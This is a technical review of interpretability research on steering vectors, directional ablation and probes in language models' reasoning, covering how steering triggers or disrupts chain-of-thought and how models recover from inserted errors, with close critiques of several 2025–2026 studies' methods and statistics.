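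A more basic difficulty is that only a dose of 1 removes the direction. A dose of α leaves a component of (1 − α)(v·x), so doses of 3, 5 and 10 reverse the original component and make it two, four and nine times as large. If the original component was −2, a dose of 5 turns it into 8, which pushes the model towards the answer's token instead of away from it. This may explain why, in one example at a dose of 5, the model began sensibly and then repeated fragments of the answer. At a dose of 10, another response consisted only of such fragments. These failures show that a large change along one direction can break the output, but they don't show that removing the direction would.

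Even at a dose of 1, a wrong answer wouldn't show that the reasoning had failed. The model could reach the right conclusion but be unable to write it, because removing this direction near the end of the model directly changes the score of the token it needs to write. This problem is especially serious in ProsQA, where the answers are invented words such as "wumpus". In one example, the model's output stayed grammatical, but it wrote "impu" instead of "impus". The altered runs also had a limit of 256 tokens, so unless the intact runs had the same limit, some answers may have changed only because the model reached it.

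The comparison between ordinary and reasoning models is no clearer. Averaged over tests and layers, 8% of answers switched for the ordinary 7B model and 14% for the R1-trained one, compared with 10% and 19% at 32B (the paper gives somewhat different averages). The difference at 7B comes entirely from ProsQA. On the other two tests, the ordinary model's answers switched more often.

The small effects on GPQA-Diamond don't show that the models tolerated the intervention either, because the measure misses any change from one wrong answer to another. It will therefore tend to show small effects on questions the model already gets wrong. Li and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that answers to difficult science questions have a more distributed representation. To test whether the reasoning itself depends on the direction, researchers could remove the direction at a fixed dose of 1 while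 the model writes its steps, and restore it before the model gives the final answer.

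## Steering reasoning with a single vector

A single vector can make a language model write out its reasoning even when prompted to answer immediately, which often raises its accuracy on maths problems by tens of percentage points. A vector can also change an answer that seemed settled before the model began to reason. But two studies that searched widely for a vector to make a model's existing reasoning more accurate found none that worked reliably, although probes could partly distinguish correct reasoning from incorrect.

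### Style, answers and accuracy

Steering can change how a model reasons, for example by making it write more steps or backtrack more often. It can change the final answer. It can also raise the share of answers that are right, which is harder. If steering corrects b answers out of n and spoils c, accuracy changes by

(b − c)/n

If steering corrects 100 of 1,000 answers and makes 100 correct ones wrong, accuracy stays the same although at least a fifth of the answers changed. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might wrongly conclude that later layers had absorbed the vector. If an experiment steers only on questions the model had answered correctly, every changed answer lowers accuracy. A high flip rate then shows that steering can control the answer, but it doesn't show whether steering can improve reasoning.

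A change of style alone can raise accuracy, because models solve more maths problems when they write out the steps. The right baseline for a gain from steering is therefore the same model's score when a prompt asks it to reason.

### Switching on written reasoning

The largest gains come from models prompted to answer directly. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) recorded the activation of every attention head at the last token of such a prompt. For each head, the direction θ points from the head's average activation on questions the model got wrong to its average on questions the model got right.

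They chose which heads to steer by looking at the first token of the answers. Right answers tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total", and wrong ones with a dollar sign. The method therefore favours heads whose direction, when added, most raises the scores of tokens that begin right answers. It steers eight heads, all in late layers. With W for a head's output matrix and σ for the standard deviation of its activations along θ, a dose α changes the residual stream to

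x' = x + α Σ σWθ

where the sum runs over the selected heads. This sum is the same for every input, so if the heads are all in one layer, steering them is equivalent to adding one fixed vector to the residual stream. In the setup that Dutta and colleagues show for Llama-3.1-8B, all eight heads are in the last of the model's 32 layers.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, instead used sparse autoencoder latents that were much more active under prompts for step-by-step reasoning than under prompts for a direct answer. They raised these latents under the direct prompt, only while the model produced the first token of its response. One latent was enough in two Llama models, so the intervention again added a single direction. The Qwen models needed five latents and the Gemma models ten.

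Both groups tested their methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, the average number of tokens generated.

| Study | Model | Direct answer | Steered | Asked to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% (93) | 83.7% (143) | 83.4% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 76.2% (68) | 89.8% (138) | 92.3% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Gemma4-12B | 49.4% (67) | 88.0% (140) | 96.1% |
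| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% |
| He and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% |

The abstract of *COMPASS* gives an average gain of 16 points on GSM8K, but the three gains in the table average 23.

The gain from steering depends heavily on how accurate the model is without it. Two studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, and its direct answers were right 66.8% of the time in one and 24.5% in the other. The first study's prompt asked for the answer "directly", and responses averaged 93 tokens. The second study's prompt added "without explanations", and responses averaged 17 tokens. The first prompt evidently let the model work through some problems anyway, which left less room for steering to improve accuracy.

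In the last-layer setup, the vector can affect the rest of the solution only by changing which tokens the model writes, because no attention head comes after that layer to read the altered activation. Steered responses open with "To" and then work through the problem in a few lines. A simple control would be to start an unsteered response with "To" and let the model continue. If accuracy rose as much, the vector's benefit would come mainly from choosing the opening word.

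This also casts doubt on what the direction represents. Dutta and colleagues call it a correctness direction because they computed it from right and wrong answers, but right answers more often began with a derivation. The direction may therefore mainly separate prompts the model was about to work through from those it was about to answer immediately.

The controls show that both the choice of heads and the direction matter. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, steering raised Llama's accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%. Steering random heads from the same layer gave 41.1%, and steering the chosen heads along random directions gave 39.7%. The gain from steering is only 21 questions out of 500, so a control on GSM8K, where the gain was much larger, would be more informative. On GSM8K, reversing the vector cut Llama's accuracy from 65.0% without steering to 46.8%, probably because it suppressed derivations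 that the model would otherwise have written.

Much of the effect came from very few heads. Steering eight heads raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K by 18.7 points, and steering only the best head raised it by 10. However, the steering was extreme, at about 16 standard deviations in Llama and 26 in Qwen, so we can learn little from these experiments about how the models use these heads at their normal activations.

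### A switch for reasoning, not a measure of its quality

Raising a latent for a single token can change a whole solution because the model continues from what it has already written, as it did when steering one token made it refuse. Llama's most likely first tokens on GSM8K were numbers and symbols, but steering made "Let" the most likely. The benefit dropped sharply when He and colleagues raised the latent at the second token or later.

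The latent does not simply track step-by-step wording. When Llama was prompted to restate the problem using words such as "First" and "Next" but to do no calculations, the latent was even less active than under the direct prompt. It does not track correctness either. Among responses with written reasoning, the correlation between the latent's peak early activation and correctness was −0.02.

The latent's correlation with the type of prompt was also only 0.14. Its peak averaged 0.10 (standard deviation 0.41) when the prompt asked for reasoning and 0.01 when it did not. These numbers would arise if the latent were active on only about one problem in 18. The model may therefore usually start reasoning without the latent, which would make it a sufficient trigger but not the normal one. This resembles the dormant directions Makelov and colleagues warned about, where an intervention can act through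 a route the model rarely uses.

The effect of steering also depends on how researchers find the direction. He and colleagues compared their latents with the plain difference between average activations under the two prompts. Adding this difference raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to 68.4%, almost as much as the latent did, but left Qwen3-4B at 34.6%, compared with 34.5% without steering. A researcher who had tried only this difference in Qwen might have concluded that no small intervention could make the model reason.

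To test whether 25 latents were necessary for reasoning, He and colleagues suppressed them throughout Qwen3-4B's written reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61% to 12%, while the average response grew from 421 to 479 tokens. They conclude that the latents contribute to reliable reasoning and not just to length.

But some of these responses may have been cut off by a length limit. On GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, the same model's reasoning averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, which suggests a limit of about 512. If the same limit applied on GSM8K, many of the suppressed responses probably ended before they reached an answer. A limit would also explain why asking for reasoning lowered the GPQA score from 33% to 19%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. He et al. attribute the drop to GPQA's weak reliance on multi-step reasoning. But a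 version of Llama that was trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and wrote over 3,500 tokens per question improved from 34% to 43% when asked to reason, and to 41% when steered.

Steering can also change a model's habits as it reasons. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Venhoff and colleagues (2025), who found vectors that change how often reasoning models backtrack, express uncertainty or test examples. The paper also cites work that raised accuracy by steering how often a model reflects or switches approach. Changing a habit improves accuracy only if the model did it too often or too rarely.

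### Answers that are readable before the reasoning begins

Sometimes a probe can predict a model's answer before the model has written any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studied this in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The researchers took the activations at the last token before the reasoning and subtracted the average for questions that later got a "no" from the average for those that got a "yes". They used the resulting direction first as a probe and then as a steering vector.

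They also tested how much each answer depended on the written reasoning. In 50 correct responses per task, they replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Task | Probe AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy without / with reasoning | Answers changed by ellipsis | Answers changed by flawed reasoning |
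|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% / 87.8% | 2% | 70% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 89.8% / 88.6% | 0% | 18% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.956 | 77.8% / 89.0% | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4% / 89.6% | 20% | 38% |

On social behaviour, the answer seems nearly fixed before the model reasons. On anachronisms, the model did not need its reasoning to reach the answer, but flawed reasoning could usually overturn it. Sports plausibility shows most clearly that an answer can be readable in the activations before the model has settled on it. The probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly, yet about half of the answers changed when the reasoning was removed. Cox and colleagues suggest that the probe reads general concepts, such as impossibility, rather than a stored answer. If so, the model may still need the written reasoning to turn the concept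 into an answer.

To test whether the direction affects the answer, they added it at every token after the prompt, using questions the model had answered correctly. The control was a random perpendicular vector of the same length. The chosen direction flipped more answers than the random vector in every model and task. The gap was widest in the larger models, mainly because random vectors had less effect on them. This is some evidence that larger models tolerate arbitrary directions better, although a comparison of five models cannot separate size from other differences. Strong random vectors generally flipped about half of the answers, the rate expected from guessing.

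Some of the steered reasoning was coherent but relied on invented facts. In one example, a model had correctly labeled a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. When steered, it wrote that he is a basketball player and changed its answer. In another example, a model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit but then labeled the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

Steering often damaged the reasoning as well as redirecting it. An AI judge classified the reasoning behind a sample of 200 flipped answers. It found false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them in 108, and true premises with a conclusion that did not follow in 40. It found invented premises that supported the new answer in only 47. Cox and colleagues argue that such cases show intact reasoning aimed at a different conclusion.

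The vector was also applied while the model wrote its final answer, so it could have pushed the model toward "yes" or "no" regardless of what the reasoning had concluded. That would explain the limes example. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and propose stopping the steering before the final answer. If the answer still flipped, the effect would have to come through the reasoning text or through activations that later tokens attend to.

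They repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, an open model trained to reason at length before answering. The vector flipped few answers, even for anachronisms, where the probe's AUROC was above 0.9. They speculate that such a model relies more on its written reasoning and less on a decision made early. This result comes from only one model, and the vector might have needed a different layer or strength.

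### A search task with a checkable state at every step

It is usually hard to tell whether a half-finished piece of written reasoning is on the right track. Nwadike and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model from scratch on ChainSearch, an arithmetic puzzle based on the numbers round of a television game show. The model gets six numbers and a target. At each step it combines two numbers into one, and it can write BACK to return to an earlier state.

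One training example has the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425. The trace first multiplies 6 by 75, which leaves 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450. It then goes back to the six original numbers, multiplies 10 by 50 to get 500, and subtracts 75 to reach 425. It ends with SUCCESS and the full expression, (10 × 50) − 75.

After every step, the target is either still reachable from the remaining numbers or not. If only 450 and 10 were left, for example, the model could make 460, 440, 4,500 or 45, but not 425. Each activation has two labels, which record whether the target is still reachable and whether the final expression will be right. The paper mistakenly gives the state after 6 × 75 as an example in which the target is unreachable, when 450 − (10 + 3 × 50/10) = 425, though it describes the labels used in the experiments as exact.

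The model has four layers and 3 million parameters, and it gave a correct final expression on 71% of test problems. Its small size made a broad search affordable. The researchers looked for directions in every attention head, at every layer of the residual stream, in every MLP output and in the final activation before the unembedding. They did this at several kinds of token, including the numbers being combined, the result, BACK and SUCCESS. They built the directions in three ways:

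- the weights of a linear probe that predicts correctness
- the average activation on correct cases minus the average on incorrect ones
- a vector optimised directly to make a correct final expression more likely

From early in a trace, probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. That final figure is less impressive than it looks, because the model has already written most of its working and a probe can score well by detecting whether the written steps have reached the target.

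The researchers then steered with 236 selected combinations of direction, location and strength, and compared each with unsteered runs on the same problems. When they steered attention heads, no setting corrected more than 5 of the 256 answers. Steering with the difference of averages corrected 5 wrong answers and spoiled 4 right ones, and steering with the optimised vector corrected 5 and spoiled 3. Steering all 22 available heads along the probe directions corrected 3 and spoiled 7. At 71% accuracy, about 74 of the 256 unsteered answers would have been wrong, so 5 corrections amount to about 7% of the errors.

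More frequent steering changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. Reversing a vector did not reliably reverse its effect, and steering heads that clearly separated correct from incorrect cases worked no better than steering random heads. The vectors also changed how long the traces were, how often the model backtracked and whether its final expression was well formed.

These results rule out a large benefit from the vectors tested, but not a small one. The optimised vector that corrected 5 answers and spoiled 3 had a net gain of 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.4 to 2.9. The search over strengths was also coarse. The most systematic comparison of strengths used only 16 problems per setting, of which the model would normally fail about five, so the researchers could easily have missed the best strength.

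The researchers trained the optimised vector with the earlier steps of each trace held fixed. Training therefore made a correct last line more likely, even after a failed search, but did not teach the model to choose better steps during the search. This limits what otherwise looks like the strongest test, since nobody had to guess what correctness looks like inside the model. In the residual stream and the MLPs, the optimised vectors were hardly closer to the other two kinds of direction than random vectors would be, so the directions that best revealed correctness differed from those that best promoted it.

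### Medical errors that a probe can partly detect

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, found a similar gap in a much larger model. Llama-3.1-8B answered each multiple-choice medical question ten times, writing out its reasoning. Liu labels a wrong answer "overthinking" if at least six of the ten attempts at the same question were right. The response must also be over 200 tokens, but more than 99% of wrong responses are that long, so the label does not show that lengthy reasoning caused the error.

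Overthinking errors should be unusually easy to correct, because the model normally gets the question right. A probe on the last token of a response distinguished them from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. The abstract labels the 71.6% as balanced accuracy, but the main text gives 62.3% for that measure. Distinguishing overthinking errors from correct responses was easier, at 81.5%.

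Liu tested 29 ways of adding fixed vectors, as well as other interventions, on 1,273 test questions.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Add the direction for the detected type of error | −0.2 |
| Add such directions at three layers | +0.2 |
| Add such directions at five layers | −1.6 |
| Add what the directions for all types of error have in common | −12.1 |
| Remove the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
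| Remove a random direction (mean of ten) | +0.3 |
| Apply a learned nonlinear correction | +2.8 |
| Take a majority vote over ten responses | +7.4 |

The added directions all point from errors towards correct answers, but none reliably helped. In the runs that Liu examined in more detail, steering still changed between 38% and 56% of the answers and shifted them towards one of the answer letters. To check the code, Liu successfully used the same method to steer the model towards refusing requests.

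The model also had room to improve, since a majority vote over its responses gained 7.4 points. The vote corrects every overthinking error in the data used to define the term, because an error counts as overthinking only if most responses to the question are right. The gain on new test questions doesn't follow from this definition, so it is a real improvement, though it requires ten responses per question instead of one.

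Liu favors the explanation that the model represents these errors along directions it also needs for the task. The overthinking direction overlaps heavily with the direction that separates correct answers from errors in general, so pushing activations along it disturbs more than the intended signal. The refusal direction has almost no such overlap. But this comparison covers only two directions, and Liu accepts a rival account in which the overthinking direction is itself a necessary part of correct reasoning. Under either account, removing the direction should do damage.

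Another difficulty is that the signal Liu used becomes clear only as the model writes. At the end of the prompt, a probe for overthinking was 54.4% accurate, where chance was 50%. The main vectors come from the last token of finished responses, so a model that is still working out a diagnosis may not use the same direction in the same way.

A separate correctness probe is still useful for deciding when to trust an answer. When Liu kept only the 60% of test answers that the probe rated highest, accuracy was 5.5 points higher than on the full set. This works as long as errors can be detected from the activations, even if changing the activations can't correct them.

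### Why a failed correction is weak evidence of redundancy

Steering usually adds more of a signal, which can fail to improve accuracy even when the model has no other way of carrying the same information. Such a failure therefore doesn't show that the signal is redundant. Redundancy concerns how the model performs when the signal is missing.

The direction v may indicate success without causing it. Suppose a ChainSearch model checks whether the target, 425, is among its current numbers and, if so, writes a signal along v. A probe on v would predict success perfectly. Adding v when the target is missing would not add 425 to those numbers. At most, it might make the model write SUCCESS too early. If v served only to trigger that word, steering along v could never help the model find a better calculation, even though the model would have no second copy of the signal.

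A fixed vector also cannot specify the next step on a particular problem, because the right step varies. It may be 10 × 50 on a problem with a target of 425, and 9 + 12 on another. The same vector can prompt both steps only if the model already has the right one available and needs just a general prompt to use it. That is why a fixed vector can switch on written reasoning, where one instruction suits every problem, but has more trouble correcting individual mistakes. This fits Hu and colleagues' experiment on logical reading, where a question's own correction worked far more often than one borrowed from another question.

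Liu's learned correction also suggests that some of the errors can be corrected if the change can vary with the input. The correction is a small neural network that computes a different change for each activation. It fixed 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct answers wrong. This modest gain came from one of many interventions, so it needs replication.

A vector may also have little effect because what it adds is already present. When He and colleagues steered models already prompted to reason, accuracy on GSM8K changed by −0.1 to +4.8 points, compared with gains of 25 to 66 points under the direct prompt. This small effect, too, could occur without any backup.

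Researchers can separate these cases by measuring more than accuracy. If later layers absorb the vector, the displacement should shrink before it reaches the output, and few answers should change. If corrections and new errors cancel out, many answers will change while accuracy stays the same. To test for redundancy, researchers need to remove the direction, preferably along with the suspected backup. When Liu removed the overthinking direction, 131 wrong answers became right and 177 right answers became wrong. A full backup should have prevented that loss. But the loss was about two standard deviations from the average for the ten random directions, and random directions are a weak control for removing a direction.

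## Recovery in the written reasoning

Reasoning models usually still reach the right answer after researchers insert a wrong sentence into their written reasoning. Models visibly recover much less often when a steering vector stays on for the whole response. When researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics, it openly started again and improved in only 3.8% of responses. In both cases the model can recover by reading what it has already written, even if its activations remain disturbed.

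### How a model can recover while the vector stays on

Suppose a researcher adds a vector at layer 33 of an 80-layer model, at every token of the response. The earlier layers still process the question and the response so far exactly as they would without steering. If the question is about probability and the response has drifted to body postures, these layers can detect the mismatch, which may lead the model to write a phrase such as "Wait, I made a mistake". The model then conditions every later token on that phrase, and returning to the question is the natural continuation.

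The later layers remain steered because the vector keeps pushing each new token towards the irrelevant topic, and attention in those layers also uses the steered activations of earlier tokens. This kind of recovery therefore needs neither absorption nor compensation.

### Steering towards an irrelevant topic

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five Llama and Gemma models 38 everyday requests, such as how to organise a closet. At every token of the response, they added the direction of one randomly chosen SAE latent. They excluded latents that were normally active on the request. They also excluded abstract latents, because drift towards a concrete topic is easier to recognise. For each latent, they looked for the steering strength at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. Unsteered responses scored about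 90.

Another language model split each response into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started over, and scored each attempt on how well it answered the request and avoided the irrelevant topic. The restart rate is the share of responses with at least two attempts. The recovery rate is the share of all responses in which the last attempt scored higher than the first.

In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability, and the latent concerned body positions. The model began by telling the reader to stand with feet together and count each "zap" in the body, which scored 0. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. This second attempt scored 75, although it included a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

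| Llama-3.3-70B | Restart rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not steered | 0% | 0% |
| Steered | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steered, with an instruction to watch for drift | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Steered, 26 selected latents removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steered, 26 random latents removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Steered with vectors from Wikipedia topics | 5.4% | 3.6% |

Explicit recovery was rare. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered in under 1% of responses. Only about half of the restarts scored higher than the first attempt. Any rise counted, and first attempts averaged only 26, so some second attempts would have scored higher by chance.

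In other ways, 3.8% understates how often the model recovered, because it is a share of all responses, including those that never left the topic. Scores tended to be either high or near zero, so an average of 26 suggests that about three in ten responses stayed on topic. Among the rest, the recovery rate would be a little over 5%. The measure also misses cases where the model returned to the question without comment. McKenzie and colleagues built a second automatic judge to detect these, but dropped it because a human gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to responses that the judge had rated 8 or higher.

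Recovery also occurred only within a narrow range of steering strengths. Weak steering caused no disruption to recover from, while strong steering produced repetition or nonsense. A test at a single strength could therefore miss recovery.

The instruction in the table told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. With this instruction, the model restarted over four times as often, but the share of restarts that helped stayed at about half. Training Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction also made it restart more often without raising the share that helped. McKenzie and colleagues report on their project page that its recovery rate rose from 0.4% to 18.3%, well above that of the 70-billion-parameter model without this training. Small models may have low recovery rates partly because they seldom write restart phrases.

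### Latents that contribute to restarting

To find parts of the model involved in restarting, McKenzie and colleagues compared requests paired with their own responses and requests paired with responses to something else. They selected 26 latents whose activity differed between the two. Subtracting these latents' contributions during steering cut the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%. First attempts scored about the same as before, so a reduction in drift alone does not explain the drop in restarts.

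This control is stronger than most random-direction controls because the random latents matched the selected ones in how often and how strongly they were active. Removing the random latents therefore took away a comparable amount of signal, but it did not reduce restarts.

Still, three quarters of the restarts occurred anyway. Other parts of the model may do the same job, or the 26 latents may only make certain phrases more likely, so the remaining restarts alone are not evidence of redundancy. The latents also differ from one another. Eighteen were more active on mismatched responses and eight on matched ones, and their automatic labels range from hesitation markers to document formatting.

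A test on 20 new requests adds little evidence. Removing all 26 latents lowered the recovery rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, removing only the eighteen lowered it to 3.3%, and removing only the eight lowered it to 2.9%. The paper describes these as reductions of 30% to 45%, but the first is only 24%. The four rates correspond to about 12, 9, 8 and 7 recoveries in about 240 responses each, too few to rank the rates reliably.

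### Reading the text or sensing the vector

Off-topic text can trigger a restart without any steering, so a restart does not necessarily show that the model detected a disturbance in its activations. McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses as the start of its own response. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the excerpt, and about 95% of those restarts improved the score.

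With steering on throughout, the model restarted on only 2% to 3% of the same requests. That comparison is unfair because the researchers chose requests whose responses stayed off topic long enough to supply the text, which excludes early restarts. A more informative comparison is how often restarts helped, which was only about half the time under steering and 95% without it. The vector therefore seems to interfere mainly with the second attempt.

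Even without steering, the model continued at least 86% of the off-topic openings without explicitly restarting. Models often fail to correct their own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot", in which a model misses errors in its own output that it corrects when they come from someone else. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average blind-spot rate of 64.5% across fourteen open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that the models could often find the error but did not check for it.

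A second control asked what keeps the model on topic after a restart. Once it has written a few relevant sentences, these might be enough to carry the rest of the response. McKenzie and colleagues used 447 episodes of recovery and scored how relevant the text was under continued steering:

| Text before the scored part | Mean relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| Relevant text of matched length, written without steering | 30.4 |
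| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

The researchers conclude that recent relevant text explains about half of the improvement, and suggest that the rest may come from the wording of the correction or from internal mechanisms that resist the vector. But the comparison favours the last row. The episodes were recoveries, so the researchers already knew that the text after the restart had scored well, whereas the other two rows come from new runs that could score well or badly. A fairer test would also generate new continuations from the restart phrase and count the failures.

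### Inserting errors into written reasoning

Editing the text itself isolates the part of recovery that depends on the model reading its earlier reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had solved. They cut each model's reasoning 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, changed the text, and let the same model continue eight times.

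Two of the changes, a correct step from another model and a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far, were meant to be harmless. Two added noise, either random characters or a Wikipedia paragraph. The other three were a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, and the start of a chain of thought about an unrelated topic. A model passed if at least five of its eight continuations gave the right answer.

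Most models passed on nearly all problems, whatever the change. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model did worst. On the logic problems, the researchers also inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them:

| Model | Accuracy after one wrong step | After five |
|---|---|---|
| R1-trained Qwen 1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% |
| R1-trained Llama 8B | 95.0% | 88.1% |
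| R1-trained Qwen 14B | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% |

Some of the small model's failures may have nothing to do with the inserted step, since a model that solves a problem once may not solve it again. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) avoids this confusion by expressing recovery as a share of the model's success without the perturbation. The choice of problems also favours the larger models, because any problem a 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve is probably easy for a 32-billion-parameter one, which could solve it again from the beginning.

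Recovery depended much more on which model continued the reasoning than on which model started it. QwQ-32B had a pass rate of 97.1% when it continued the smallest model's reasoning after an intervention. The smallest model's pass rate was 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's reasoning, only slightly higher than the 65.3% it had when continuing its own.

Paraphrasing did the most harm on maths, although it was meant to preserve the content, while noise did the most harm on science and logic. Von Recum and colleagues attribute the effect of paraphrasing to a drop in expressed doubt. Normally, about 15% of sentences in the models' reasoning expressed doubt about what came before. This share rose after the other changes but fell to about 8% after a paraphrase, as the models adopted its more confident style.

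Doubt is a plausible explanation, but the paraphrase differed from the other changes in more than style. It replaced all the reasoning so far, whereas the others affected a single step. An automatic check also found that 7% of the maths paraphrases were not equivalent to the original, so some may have introduced errors.

Adding "Wait" tests the role of doubt more directly. On logic problems, it raised the pass rate by 20.5 percentage points when it followed an unrelated opening inserted 10% of the way through the reasoning. When it followed a wrong step inserted at the same point, it raised the rate by less than 1 point. Most models already recovered from wrong steps, which left little room for improvement.

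### When models fail to recover

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, got a much less favourable result. They started the models' reasoning with text that was irrelevant, answered a slightly different question or led to a wrong answer. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% of its original value. When asked, the models could usually tell that the irrelevant text was unhelpful, but they often continued it when it appeared as their own reasoning.

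Von Recum and colleagues inserted a step after correct reasoning about the right question, whereas Yang and colleagues put the inserted text first, so the model had no earlier reasoning of its own to return to. Their inserted text could be as long as a complete solution. Larger models were no better at recovering from short irrelevant openings, and the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

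Models that expressed doubt did not always recover either. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of a 70-billion-parameter model. In 29 of them, the model re-evaluated its reasoning at least once, but it was checking its work on the wrong question.

### The cost in length

A model may need many more tokens to recover. Von Recum and colleagues measured how much longer the reasoning became, excluding the inserted text. The medians and means below are across their nine models.

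| Change to the reasoning | Median change in length | Mean change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | +6% | +50% |
| Paraphrase | −37% | +28% |
| Random characters | +18% | +86% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | +158% | +229% |
| Wrong step | +16% | +58% |
| False mathematical fact | +20% | +64% |
| Unrelated opening | +35% | +96% |

The means are misleading because one model, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote more than four times as much after every change. It did so even after a correct step, so recovering from an error can't explain the extra length. A typical model wrote only a little more when it rejected a wrong step, but more than twice as much after an irrelevant paragraph.

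The number of extra tokens used in recovery can also vary greatly between runs of one model. *AgentPerturb* (2026) disturbed the interactions of models that use tools over many turns. In a case study of Hunyuan-3-High, successful runs used 73% more tokens on average, but the median barely changed because a few very long runs caused the increase. Experiments that record only final accuracy don't capture this increase, and a low token limit would turn some of these slow recoveries into failures.

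### When there was nothing to recover from

A right answer after an inserted error shows recovery only if the error would otherwise have changed the answer. The tests that replaced written reasoning with an ellipsis showed that some answers hardly depend on the written steps. When an error is inserted late, the right result may also already be in the text, which could partly explain why changes near the end did less harm. To check, researchers could stop the reasoning at the point of insertion and ask for an answer immediately.

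The same problem affects a result in *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), which gave 13 models partly written solutions to school maths problems. An arithmetic error lowered small models' accuracy by 50% to 60%, while unnecessary steps lowered accuracy by at most 6%. But in the paper's example of unnecessary steps, the partly written solution already contains the final answer, so the model only has to copy it.

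In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed one number in a correct solution and checked by hand that the change would lead to a wrong answer if the model followed it. They then separated recoveries in which the model pointed out the error from those in which it silently continued with the right number. In one example, a question states that each acre produces 5 tons of grapes. The researchers changed the 5 to a 7 in the solution, and the model multiplied by 5 without comment.

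A model that recovers silently may still have used its written reasoning. Here the text was redundant because the question contained a second copy of the number. Yee and colleagues varied this redundancy by changing a number that also appeared earlier, a newly calculated number, or both appearances of a calculated number. GPT-4 recovered most often in the first case and least often in the last. The last case resembles the joint-removal test because no intact copy remained and the model had to repeat the calculation.

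### From an inserted sentence to a persistent vector

A model that can reject a wrong sentence inserted into its reasoning may still not withstand steering or directional ablation. The inserted sentence leaves the model itself intact, so it can still check the sentence and write a correction. A vector that acts on every token can interfere with both steps. In one experiment, researchers removed a whole layer from Qwen, and the model made a false division that it never corrected. Because errors compound over a long solution, even partly losing the ability to correct them could substantially lower accuracy.

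Conversely, a model could withstand small changes along every activation direction and still follow a false statement inserted into its reasoning to a wrong answer. Later layers may cancel the effect of a weak added vector before it changes a single word, while an inserted sentence is always part of the text that the model reads.

Researchers could separate these effects by steering a model until it makes an error and then comparing three ways of continuing: leaving the vector on, switching it off but keeping the activations stored for earlier tokens, or switching it off and recomputing those activations from the text. McKenzie and colleagues compared the first and third on requests for explanations. Repeating that comparison on multi-step problems and counting the errors the model corrects would show how much of its robustness comes from its activations and how much from processing its written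 reasoning again.
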